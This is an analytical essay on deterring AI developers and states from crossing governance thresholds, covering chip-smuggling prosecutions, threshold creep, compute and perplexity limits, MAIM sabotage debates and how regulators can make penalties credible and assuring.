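A company can doubt that a rule will survive and still be afraid to break it. If Nvidia expects the government to allow a chip next year, it can legally lobby, keep in touch with its customers and wait. A broker who ships the chip today can go to prison even if the government later drops the rule. The Justice Department brings the criminal cases, so a broker cannot learn much about the risk of prosecution from Commerce's licensing decisions.

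EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five federal prosecutions with 14 defendants. Willy Sun, a Taiwanese broker, pleaded guilty to four counts on 12 November and is under home detention in New York. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, has pleaded not guilty. Another defendant is still at large. In one case, a judge excluded key evidence. Prosecutors in Taiwan have indicted nine people.

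These cases probably frighten individuals more than the ZTE settlement reassures them. ZTE could pay to settle, but a broker facing prison usually can't. Large companies learn less from these cases, because neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant. Rosenberg and Tama recommend penalizing large and small firms in many industries, so that every kind of firm sees a risk. But prosecutors can charge only those they have evidence against, and the Justice Department has not alleged wrongdoing by Nvidia, so the lack of charges against Nvidia is not a sign of leniency.

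Nvidia's conduct suggests that it takes investigations seriously. In 2024, Commerce began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips. Commerce asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia's top lawyer decided this after Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let Nvidia inspect all its shipments. The request for records may have prompted the inspections or made the lawyer less patient, but the dates alone cannot prove it.

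At the same hearing, Huang said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed had done so and that his company had obeyed the law. Three days earlier, Nvidia had announced new compliance posts. *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* (Morales 2026) lists a chief compliance officer, a chief security officer and a vice president for intelligence and national security. Huang's written testimony also mentions a new board committee on export controls.

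The timing suggests that Nvidia was responding to Congress and the threat of prosecution, since it had gone through years of changing chip rules without creating these posts. But new posts are weak evidence of what a company believes. Five days after BIS activated the denial order, ZTE (2018) described its global team of experts and a compliance committee led by its chief executive. The company had just admitted making false statements about disciplining its staff. Nvidia's posts will be better evidence if the people who hold them turn down profitable sales.

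Doubts about policy could still spread to enforcement. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) quotes a source saying that smuggling cases "died inside Commerce". If that is true, a company with friends in the department had less to fear than the published penalties implied. But the same report says that investigators took their concerns to the FBI. When several agencies can each bring a case, a company that has persuaded one not to act is still at risk from the others.

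The Senate is now trying to stop Huang and Lutnick from waiting for attention to move on. The committee has authorized a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear on 17 December. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, warning Huang that this was not "a series of hearings you must endure and then hope it fades". Brokers have more reason to watch the courts, where Liaw is due to appear in May 2027 and a judge will sentence Sun that September. A light sentence for Sun could encourage smuggling more than another change in the licensing rules would.

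## Small steps past a threshold by many developers

A developer that wants to get past a limit without openly defying the government can go slightly over, wait to see whether anyone objects, and then go slightly further. Schelling called these salami tactics.

### The child at the water

In Schelling's example, a parent tells a child not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts its feet in, which isn't quite going in. If the parent allows this, the child stands up, with no more of its body in the water than before. Then the child wades, at first no deeper and then a little deeper, arguing that going back and forth makes the depth average out. Soon the parent is calling to the child not to swim out of sight.

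Each thing the child does is barely different from what the parent has just allowed, so a parent who objects to wading has to explain why standing in the water was all right. Schelling thought people could test a limit this way when there was no sharp break between minor and major violations. Challengers can also pass a step off as a mistake. A state can fly an aircraft across a border, then blame the pilot if anyone protests and do it again if nobody does. Similarly, an AI company could say that a training run exceeded a limit because the model learned more slowly than expected.

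Deterrers have good reasons to let small violations pass. No country starts a war because a few drunken soldiers wander across its border, and people who guard their legal rights still settle out of court because litigation is expensive. But small steps can be dangerous for the challenger too, since it doesn't know how many the deterrer will accept. Schelling thought the Soviets had been taking such steps in Cuba for a long time, apparently without realizing that American patience had a limit.

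### Arms for Ukraine

The political scientist Dan Altman defines a fait accompli as a limited gain that a state makes at a rival's expense, betting that the rival will accept the loss rather than escalate. In *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), he counted more than a hundred such seizures of territory since 1918, but only about a dozen cases in which a state got territory by openly threatening its owner. The count is evidence that states often act first and leave the other side to decide whether to fight. It is weaker evidence about long series of small steps, because many of the seizures were single events.

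In later work on the Berlin blockade, Altman described how challengers can get around a red line that is arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or impossible to verify. AI policy offers examples of each weakness. Nothing special happens to a model at exactly 10^26 training operations, "dangerous capability" can mean many things, a rule about training may ignore improvements made afterward, and outsiders can't easily check a ban on secret research.

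Western arms deliveries to Ukraine show how this works when there are many challengers. On the day Russia invaded in February 2022, Vladimir Putin threatened anyone who interfered with consequences they had never seen in their history. Western governments at first sent mostly shoulder-fired missiles. They added howitzers and long-range rocket launchers within months, tanks and cruise missiles in 2023, and F-16 fighters in 2024. In September 2022, Russia's foreign ministry warned that the United States would become a party to the war if it supplied longer-range missiles. The United States began supplying them in 2023 and let Ukraine fire them into Russia in November 2024.

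No government had to go much further than another already had. Britain promised tanks in January 2023, and eleven days later the United States and Germany, which had been holding back, did the same. Russia would have had to single out one of them for a step that several were taking. It never openly attacked any of them, although it loosened its nuclear doctrine and fired a new type of missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro after the November 2024 decision.

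The sequence fits Schelling's account, but it doesn't prove that small steps caused Russia's restraint. Russia may never have intended to fight NATO over arms deliveries, in which case sending the fighters in 2022 might have been just as safe. The governments also coordinated their deliveries, whereas AI companies are rivals, but competition can have the same effect because a company that sees a competitor go slightly past a limit has a reason to go at least as far.

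### How twenty developers move a limit

Threshold creep is the gradual shift of a tolerated limit through steps that are each too small to provoke a response. Suppose a regulator limits some measure of a model's power to 100, but in practice tolerates any model that is no more than 2% above the highest it has already let pass. One developer that takes four steps reaches about 108. If 20 developers take four steps each, and each step starts from the last level tolerated, the limit moves almost fivefold:

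100 × 1.02^80 ≈ 488

| Developers taking four steps each | Total steps | Level the regulator ends up tolerating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 108 |
| 5 | 20 | 149 |
| 10 | 40 | 221 |
| 20 | 80 | 488 |

The limit also rises faster with more developers. If each takes one step a year, a lone developer needs four years to reach 108, while 20 developers reach 149 in the first year. This example exaggerates the danger if only a few developers can build models near the limit, since the others never raise it.

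Suppose a model at the original limit is expected to cause $200 million of harm, and the harm rises in proportion to the level. The first step adds $4 million and the last about $19 million. If punishing a developer costs the regulator $40 million, no single step is worth punishing, yet the 80 steps together add $775 million. Each developer can also truthfully say that it went only 2% further than a competitor the regulator did not punish.

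A regulator that looked ahead would compare the $40 million with everything that might follow. If punishing the first step had even a 6% chance of preventing all 80, it would be worth doing. But if the other developers would continue anyway, the punishment would prevent only the harm from one step. The regulator then faces the same choice at the next step and may again decide to let it pass.

Small steps past a threshold can weaken a rule without harming the regulator's reputation for resolve. Developers may still believe that the regulator would punish a large violation but disagree about where the line now is. Similarly, in Schelling's hypothetical, the Soviets take California and assume that the Americans no longer mean to defend Texas.

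### Computing power and capability tests

The simplest AI threshold is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's AI safety law, SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company can count operations fairly exactly, but it can build a more capable model without using more operations.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He said that a threshold of 10^26 alone would miss some capable models, and that reliance on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 since June. A commenter discussing the announcement on *backslashN's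 Shortform* (2026) pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more than 10^26. That threshold may therefore still cover the biggest models, but it is a poor guide to which ones are dangerous.

Lowering the threshold helps only for a while. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a fifth each year, they cancel out a tenfold reduction in the threshold in about 17 months. This can happen without anyone breaking the rule, just as Nvidia broke no rule when it redesigned its chips to fit under export limits.

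Capability tests come closer to measuring what governments worry about, such as whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. But Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no equal-sized units like the degrees on a thermometer. If a model's score rises from 60% to 65%, the regulator can't tell from the number whether the step was small. MIRI adds that developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that they can improve a model considerably after its main training. So a company could pass a test honestly in March and have a more dangerous system by June without training a new model.

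### The perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for comparing developers' models by another measure, perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 8 means that predicting the next piece of text is, on average, as hard for the model as guessing among eight equally likely options, so a lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers often use its logarithm, called pretraining loss. Pachocki suggested that developers agree to stay within common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people can better understand and monitor AI.

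Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. If people become more able mainly by using AI, the limits would rise with the technology they are supposed to restrain. Constantin also notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

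Perplexity falls smoothly, so developers can pass any limit on it in small steps. It can also fall quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the old rate, developers would have taken more than two years to reach a limit set 0.05 below the best existing model's loss. At the new rate, they would take less than four months, which gives a dozen companies and a regulator little time to agree on what to do next.

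Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures and several objections. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also worried in its reply that a limit would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own, and that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

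OpenAI's record supports the first objection. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in perplexity, although they were released almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would therefore have allowed most of what OpenAI achieved in those years.

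In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much a limit would slow AI progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If that held under a limit, two years of capped development would produce roughly as much progress as one uncapped year. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, or to companies that have put all their effort into the methods a limit allows.

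Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a deliberately silly example of gaming. A company could train a very capable model never to produce the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so it would pass any limit. Auditors would catch this, but a company could also change how it splits text into pieces, or train on data that happened to worsen its score, and it might be unclear whether this was cheating. They also worry that companies would accumulate unused discoveries during a pause, so that whoever broke the limit could leap ahead. A small violation could then quickly become a large one.

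They still support the proposal because even an incomplete limit would gain time, and developers could improve it later. That seems reasonable for a first agreement. However, perplexity alone is a weak threshold for a deterrer to enforce, since a developer can comply with the limit and still reach the capabilities it was meant to delay.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety policies have allowed them to weaken their safeguards if a competitor goes first. Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed that the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous capability level without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. OpenAI's April 2025 framework similarly allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI had to confirm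 that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival.

There is a serious case for such clauses, because a careful company that stops alone may lose its customers and influence while the danger continues. But each of the 20 developers in the creep calculation could also say that it would add little to the risk. If every company may relax its safeguards to just above those of the least careful one, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them.

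The clauses also give Schelling's argument a mechanism that doesn't depend on reputation. If a regulator lets one company release a dangerous model without safeguards, that may free other companies from their own promises, even if nobody doubts the regulator's resolve. The regulator therefore has an unusually strong reason to act on the first such model. OpenAI's condition that it announce any adjustment would help, because the regulator would at least know that the standard was falling.

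### The dispute over MAIM's red lines

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states threaten to sabotage each other's destabilizing AI projects. MIRI's main criticism is that the proposal doesn't clearly define which projects are destabilizing, and that a rival couldn't reliably observe them anyway. The clearest example its supporters give is fully autonomous AI research, with thousands of AI systems designing their successors. But MIRI argues that AI's contribution to research grows smoothly, so a state could approach full autonomy through salami tactics, taking steps that are each too small to provoke sabotage.

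Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of the extent to which AI builds the next version of itself. A lab's figure could rise gradually, from 90% to 92% to 94%, without crossing a threshold set at full autonomy. A company could also keep one employee who approves every experiment after a few seconds' thought, and truthfully say that its research was not fully autonomous.

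AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) explains why outsiders would struggle to see even large steps. Spies can count chips and data centres, but these are an unreliable guide to progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far fewer resources than its American competitors. There was also a lot to watch, since at least a dozen American laboratories were working on frontier models. A state could miss a breakthrough, or it could sabotage a harmless project after seeing a rival stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud service. MIRI adds that the proposal is circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a state may need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

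Hendrycks and Khoja reply that autonomous research is a useful red line, and that most projections have it taking months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to intervene. They also deny that deterrence needs exact lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have never specified how destructive, yet nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Courts apply vague words such as "reasonable" every day, and Hendrycks and Khoja call tax law, which mostly avoids such words, particularly fragile.

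Tax law is a good comparison because a precise rule shows people how to avoid it. A state that doesn't know exactly where the line is can't plan a project to stop just short of it. The power grid is a less convincing comparison, because a national blackout is sudden and obvious to everyone, while the automation of research is neither. Courts also clarify what "reasonable" means with each case, but the United States and China have no court to do this. Hendrycks and Khoja want regular talks between states to serve that purpose, and say that early, limited sabotage would itself show a rival that it had crossed a line.

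MAIM's proponents respond to the problem of observability by arguing that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal, and that inspections could improve it. This is a fair defence against the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but even a state that would certainly carry out its threat still has to notice the step first.

### Ways to hold a line

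A parent who wants to keep a child out of the water can tell it to keep its shoes on. That rule forbids some harmless paddling, but a shoe is either on or off. Some AI limits are similarly clear-cut, such as whether a company has published a model's weights or connected an untested model to the internet. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, because governments can observe both, and it accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI. An early line also leaves time to respond to a violation, but the more harmless activity a rule forbids, the harder it will be for a government to defend.

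Where no natural break exists, the regulator can measure every step from the original limit. In the creep example, a regulator that tolerated 2% above 100, rather than 2% above the last developer, would not have let anyone past 102. SB 53 does something similar for a single model by adding the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original total, so a company can't avoid the threshold by splitting one large training run into several small ones. The regulator could also publish how far each developer is above the original limit, so that nobody mistakes its tolerance for a change in the rule.

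Smaller penalties can be more believable. Suppose a 2% step is worth $5 million to a developer. The regulator could threaten a ban that would cost the developer $1 billion, but if the developer sees only a 0.3% chance of a ban over so small a step, its expected loss is $3 million and it takes the step. An automatic charge of $6 million that it is 95% sure to pay would deter it:

0.95 × $6 million = $5.7 million

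If the regulator charges $6 million for every 2% above the original limit, a developer 8% over pays $24 million, even if a competitor is already 6% over. It gains nothing by pointing to the competitor, which is paying too. But a developer that expects a breakthrough worth $500 million may choose to pay the charge, so the regulator still needs a heavier penalty for large violations.

A deterrer can also let pressure build slowly. Schelling tells how French troops occupied part of northern Italy in 1945 and said they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. Rather than attack, President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew, and it did. A government could similarly hold back a developer's chip deliveries until the developer returned below the limit. This works only if the developer depends on those chips, as the French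 army depended on American supplies.

Schelling wrote that when a deterrer can't defend every detail of a commitment, it may help "to get a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable". If a step past the threshold is worth $5 million to a developer and the penalty is $100 million, a chance of punishment just above 5% is enough to deter it. A regulator that punished one step in 15 would exceed that level and, with 20 steps a year, would need to bring only one or two cases annually.

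A court would ask why the regulator had punished this developer and not the others. To have an answer, the regulator could announce in advance that it would draw lots each quarter among all developers above the original limit. Developers below the limit would then know they were safe, and deterrence needs that assurance. Punishing by lot is much more dangerous between states, because a government whose data centre suddenly fails can't tell an occasional punishment from the start of a wider attack. Schelling himself doubted that a responsible government could keep appearing impetuous about its most important decisions.

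## When a deterrer should enforce against one AI developer among many

When a government catches one developer breaking a rule, it should punish the violation if

direct benefit + harm prevented among observers − harm from spent capacity > cost of enforcing

The direct benefit is whatever enforcement achieves in the case itself, such as taking a dangerous model off the market. The harm prevented among observers is how much more harm they would do after seeing the government back down than after seeing it enforce. This already includes any damage a retreat would do to the government's reputation, so an official who adds "and we would look weak" as a further reason counts that damage twice. The harm from spent capacity comes from violations that become more likely because the case has tied up investigators or used up a covert method.

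### A worked example

Enforcing a rule costs $10 million and has a direct benefit of $4 million. Eight other developers are watching, and a violation by any of them would do $5 million of harm. If enforcement lowers each one's chance of violating by 0.2, it prevents $8 million of harm:

8 × 0.2 × $5 million = $8 million

The total is $12 million, so enforcement pays. The table shows how easily the answer changes, with amounts in millions of dollars.

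| Situation | Direct benefit | Harm prevented among observers | Harm from spent capacity | Total | Worth a cost of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight think the case resembles theirs | 4 | 8 | 0 | 12 | Yes |
| Only four think so | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | No |
| All eight think so, but spent capacity raises each one's chance of violating by 0.1 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 | No |

The regulator would break even with six attentive observers, but no regulator can estimate these quantities precisely. When costs and benefits are this close, the regulator may do better to look for a cheaper penalty than a better estimate. A quick fine that cost $5 million to impose and achieved three quarters as much would be worth imposing in the first two situations, and also in the third if it tied up fewer investigators.

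A reduction of 0.2 is also a lot to expect, and it is impossible for a developer with only a 5% chance of violating. After a fine, paper mills were about 64% less likely to break their limits. A cut of that size equals 0.2 only if each developer's chance of violating starts at about 31%. If it started at 5%, each violation would have to do about $23 million of harm, rather than $5 million, for enforcement to be worth its cost. Reputation is therefore a better reason to punish when many developers are already tempted than when nearly all of them comply.

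### When the harm can't be undone

Suppose a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that could help people make biological weapons. If the government has a 30% chance of preventing $100 million of harm by stepping in, the expected direct benefit is $30 million. If stepping in costs $10 million, the government should do it even if no other developer learns anything from the case. It should do it even if this uses up so much enforcement capacity that each of eight other developers becomes 40 percentage points more likely to violate, which would add $16 million of expected harm.

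The day after publication, punishing the developer has no direct benefit. It would still prevent $8 million of harm among observers, but that is less than it costs. A government worried about irreversible harm should therefore spend its money on finding such projects early.

Officials can abuse this argument by calling any project a potential catastrophe. If there is only a 10% chance that the model is as dangerous as they fear, the direct benefit falls from $30 million to $3 million, and the decision again depends on the observers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think states should consider deterrence most seriously when there is substantive evidence that an AI catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage is imminent. They doubt that deterrence could stop AI progress permanently, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without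 giant data centres. They also warn that a state might fire missiles at a data centre because it mistakenly believes a rival is training its most advanced system there.

### Would states carry out MAIM's threats?

Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) expect the direct benefit of sabotage to justify it, whatever onlookers conclude. Hendrycks and Khoja compare such sabotage with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme before it could produce a bomb.

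Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, reply that the target of sabotage can deter it. A cyberattack could bring American nuclear retaliation, so Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The sabotage might also fail, since a country can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. And if American leaders thought China was bluffing about sabotage, they would continue their AI project even if the threat was sincere.

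MIRI argues that sabotage would only delay a rival, and cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges but probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. MIRI's essay also reports that American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects in the strategy games its author had seen. The sabotage slowed both sides but never stopped either.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, leaving less for research. If it ignored early, limited attacks, other states would learn how aggressive its intentions were. They also think spies and military hackers need little excuse to prepare attacks on a rival's technology, since that is already their job.

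In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney later put numbers on the disagreement, giving a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Their product is about 25%, which Delaney presents as the chance of a delay of six months or more. But the second step already includes the delay, so these figures imply a 42% chance of a delay through sabotage, and a 25% chance that the delay happens and the United States also backs down. Delaney takes the threat seriously but doesn't think it is reliable.

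One of Wildeford and Delaney's objections, that governments regarded missile attacks on data centres as unacceptable, has become weaker since they wrote. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. According to Asia Times' *What Iran's Amazon data center attacks reveal about modern war* (2026), no country had deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime before. Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reports that the attacks also hit a third centre in Bahrain and disrupted banking and payments.

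But Iran was already at war, and it hit buildings in small neighbouring states. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* interprets the strikes as part of an attempt to restore Iran's ability to deter its enemies, partly by using up their air defences. The Conversation (2026) suggests that Iran may have chosen the data centres simply because they were easy to hit. The attacks are therefore weak evidence that China would bomb a data centre in Virginia in peacetime.

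### Many targets of unequal strength

The dispute so far concerns two great powers. A government that threatened every dangerous AI project in the world would find some targets far more able to retaliate than others. The table uses invented amounts to show which of three projects the government would have reason to sabotage.

| Project's location | Harm if it succeeds | Chance that sabotage stops it | Cost, including expected retaliation | Net gain from sabotage |
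|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed rival | 1,000 | 30% | 400 | −100 |
| Mid-sized state without nuclear weapons | 300 | 50% | 50 | 100 |
| Small company in a weak state | 50 | 60% | 10 | 20 |

The government would attack the two less dangerous projects and leave the most dangerous one alone. The nuclear-armed rival would learn little from watching, because its own case is so different. Developers elsewhere would have a reason to move to a country that nobody dares attack. Hendrycks and Khoja could fairly reply that the harm in the first row is too low for a project that might end a state's independence. If it were 2,000, sabotage would bring a net gain of 200 and the threat would be credible. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how much leaders will fear superintelligence and how sure they will be that a particular project is about to produce it.

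The weakest states may be the most willing to attack. Delaney thinks Russia has more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since Russia can't otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja say such a country might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

A deterrer also gains less from stopping one project when there are many. If sabotage delays the leading project by a year but another is only three months behind, the world gets three more months before someone reaches the same point. To gain the full year, the deterrer would have to stop the second project too, and perhaps the third. The shorter delay matters less to a state that fears one particular rival, because it may not mind if its own developers or an ally's come first.

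### When obeying doesn't bring safety

A deterrer can try so hard to look tough that nobody expects complying to keep them safe. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) calls this the assurance dilemma. Steps that make a government's threats more believable can also make others doubt its promise not to punish those who comply.

Trying to build a reputation for punishing can weaken the incentive to give in. In 1975 Cambodia seized an American ship, the *Mayaguez*. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger called for air strikes even after the United States had secured the crew's release, because he wanted to discourage other hostage-takers. If a government punishes people who have given in, future challengers learn that it is willing to use force, but also that they may gain nothing by giving in.

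A developer should comply if

(chance of punishment if it violates − chance of punishment if it complies) × penalty > gain from violating

If a developer gains $50 million by violating a rule and the penalty is $100 million, the penalty deters it only if violating raises its chance of being punished by more than 50 percentage points. A regulator that punishes 70% of violators and 10% of compliant companies meets this condition, because the difference is 60 points. If the regulator becomes harsher and punishes 90% of violators and 50% of compliant companies, the difference falls to 40 points, and the developer has less reason to comply.

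Pauly gives three reasons why a target might expect punishment even if it complies. The coercer may have attached several demands to the same penalty, so that meeting one brings no relief. South Africa's leaders refused to give up their nuclear programme in the 1970s and 1980s partly because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue regardless. A target may also face other coercers who are free to punish it. Finally, complying may reveal something that leads to new demands.

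AI companies could have all three worries. A company that withdraws a model at one agency's request may still face an investigation by another. If a company reports a safety incident, the report may become the main evidence against it. A regulator could reduce these worries by attaching a separate penalty to each rule, agreeing with other agencies on which one will handle the case, and telling the company what investigators already know.

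Ransomware is an example of a threat without assurance. In May 2017 the WannaCry virus locked the files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 to unlock them. Many victims doubted they would get their files back even if they paid, and after a week only about 300 had paid. Some victims presumably had backups, so the low figure isn't entirely due to a lack of assurance.

Pauly's main evidence comes from four nuclear programmes whose governments faced demands to stop or reverse work they had already begun. Pauly expects assurance to be somewhat easier in deterrence, when the deterrer has not yet hurt anyone. Unlike Saddam Hussein, a company can also appeal to a court if a regulator breaks its word. Pauly found that Iran scaled back its nuclear weapons work in 2003 because the threat of invasion was so severe, even though nobody had tried to assure it. But its concessions were partial,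 and it moved some of the work underground.

AI makes assurance between states harder. A country that halts its project under threat has to trust that its rival won't later use its own AI to dominate it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain why an American promise not to do this might fail. A penalty that would keep the United States to its word today might seem trivial once it had overwhelming power, and its leaders or their intentions might change. They suggest adopting measures that would make domination difficult or impossible, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern how AI models behave. They think assurance is more achievable if rivals are unsure whether AI would bring such power. A government that sabotages others' projects while speeding up its own would find it very hard to give this assurance.

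### Relying less on reputation

The simplest way to avoid being caught bluffing is to make fewer threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to slow anyone's progress. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* similarly argues for restraint, partly because it does not consider China's pursuit of AI dominance an existential threat. A government that follows this advice has fewer threats to enforce. But resilience is a poor substitute for deterrence if a single model could do more damage than any defence can absorb.

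Automatic penalties can provide assurance as well as a credible threat. A regulator could suspend a developer's licence if an incident report hasn't arrived by the day it is due and restore the licence when it does, so the developer would know how to end the penalty. Pauly's concluding chapter, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, describes a threat as ideally assuring if it loses its force once the target complies, and recommends giving sanctions expiry dates. An automatic rule will sometimes punish a harmless mistake, which is tolerable for a short suspension but not for a missile strike. Officials still have to prove violations less obvious than a missing report.

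Denying developers the chips they need works even on those who doubt that anyone would punish them. According to MIRI, strategists often consider credible denial more stable than punishment and less likely to cause escalation. But limits on chips, like limits on training compute, weaken as methods improve. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a 2026 forum proposal, estimates that a fixed set of chips may become about ten times as useful each year. Denial also still depends partly on reputation, because it requires a regulator willing to punish smugglers.

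Joint enforcement makes a threat depend less on any one government's politics. The forum proposal would put most advanced chips in a few secure facilities under an international organization and let member states stop dangerous projects themselves. It acknowledges that treaties have often failed. The Soviet Union signed the convention against biological weapons while employing about 40,000 people to make them, and Russia vetoed UN Security Council action over Syria's chemical weapons.

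How a coalition makes decisions affects both its threats and its assurances. In this example, five governments judge independently whether to punish a developer. Each has a 90% chance of voting to punish a real violation and a 5% chance of wrongly voting to punish a developer that complied.

| Who has to agree | Chance of punishing a real violation | Chance of punishing a compliant developer |
|---|---|---|
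| All five | 59% | Almost zero |
| Any three | 99% | 0.1% |
| Any one | Almost 100% | 23% |

Letting any member act alone produces the most believable threat but the worst assurance. Majority voting does well on both, but these figures overstate how well if the governments all rely on the same faulty intelligence. A majority would also be unlikely to restrain a great power that disagreed with it.

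A regulator can combine these methods. It could make penalties for late reports automatic, restrict access to chips for developers its fines can't reach, and publish the order in which it will punish violators so that a small staff can deter more developers. It would then need its reputation mainly for cases that still require judgement.

### Vague and precise warnings

Delaney adds an example of how vague warnings can still deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would happen. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) recommend that the United States have two versions of its policy for deterring foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging American AI: a detailed, largely classified version for officials and a deliberately less specific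 one for the public. The government would know what it intended to do, but it could respond to an unforeseen case without openly breaking its word.

A precise warning gives the deterrer more reason to carry out its threat. In the worked example, a vague warning might leave observers unsure whether the regulator had backed down, so enforcement would lower each observer's chance of violating by only 0.1. Enforcement would then be worth $8 million, and the regulator would let the violation pass. A precise warning would restore the reduction to 0.2 and make enforcement worth $12 million, so the regulator would enforce. But if enforcement turned out to cost $15 million, the regulator would back down even after a precise warning, and would lose $8 million through later violations instead of the $4 million it would lose after a vague one.

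Vagueness is most dangerous when the target doesn't know what it must do to be safe. In 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt restricted oil exports to Japan and deliberately kept the Japanese uncertain about his policy. When Japanese negotiators offered concessions in August, he added two conditions. In November, when they were again close to complying, he made ten more demands. Japan's leaders concluded that nothing they did would end the embargo and went to war. Pauly acknowledges that no theory of coercion can fully explain the decision of such a militaristic government, but its leaders had good reason to doubt that concessions would help.

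An AI regulator should therefore state precisely which acts it forbids and how a developer can end a penalty. It can be less precise about how severe the penalty will be or which investigation it will open next. Courts usually insist on clear rules for companies anyway. Governments threatening each other have more freedom to be vague, but misunderstandings between them are more dangerous.

### Escalating to save face

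A deterrer should keep reassessing whether to continue a case once it has begun. If a regulator has spent $10 million on a lawsuit and lost the first round, that money is gone whether or not it appeals. If an appeal would cost another $8 million, have a direct benefit of $2 million, and prevent only $4 million of harm by observers, who have already seen the regulator fight hard, the regulator should drop the case, even if that is embarrassing.

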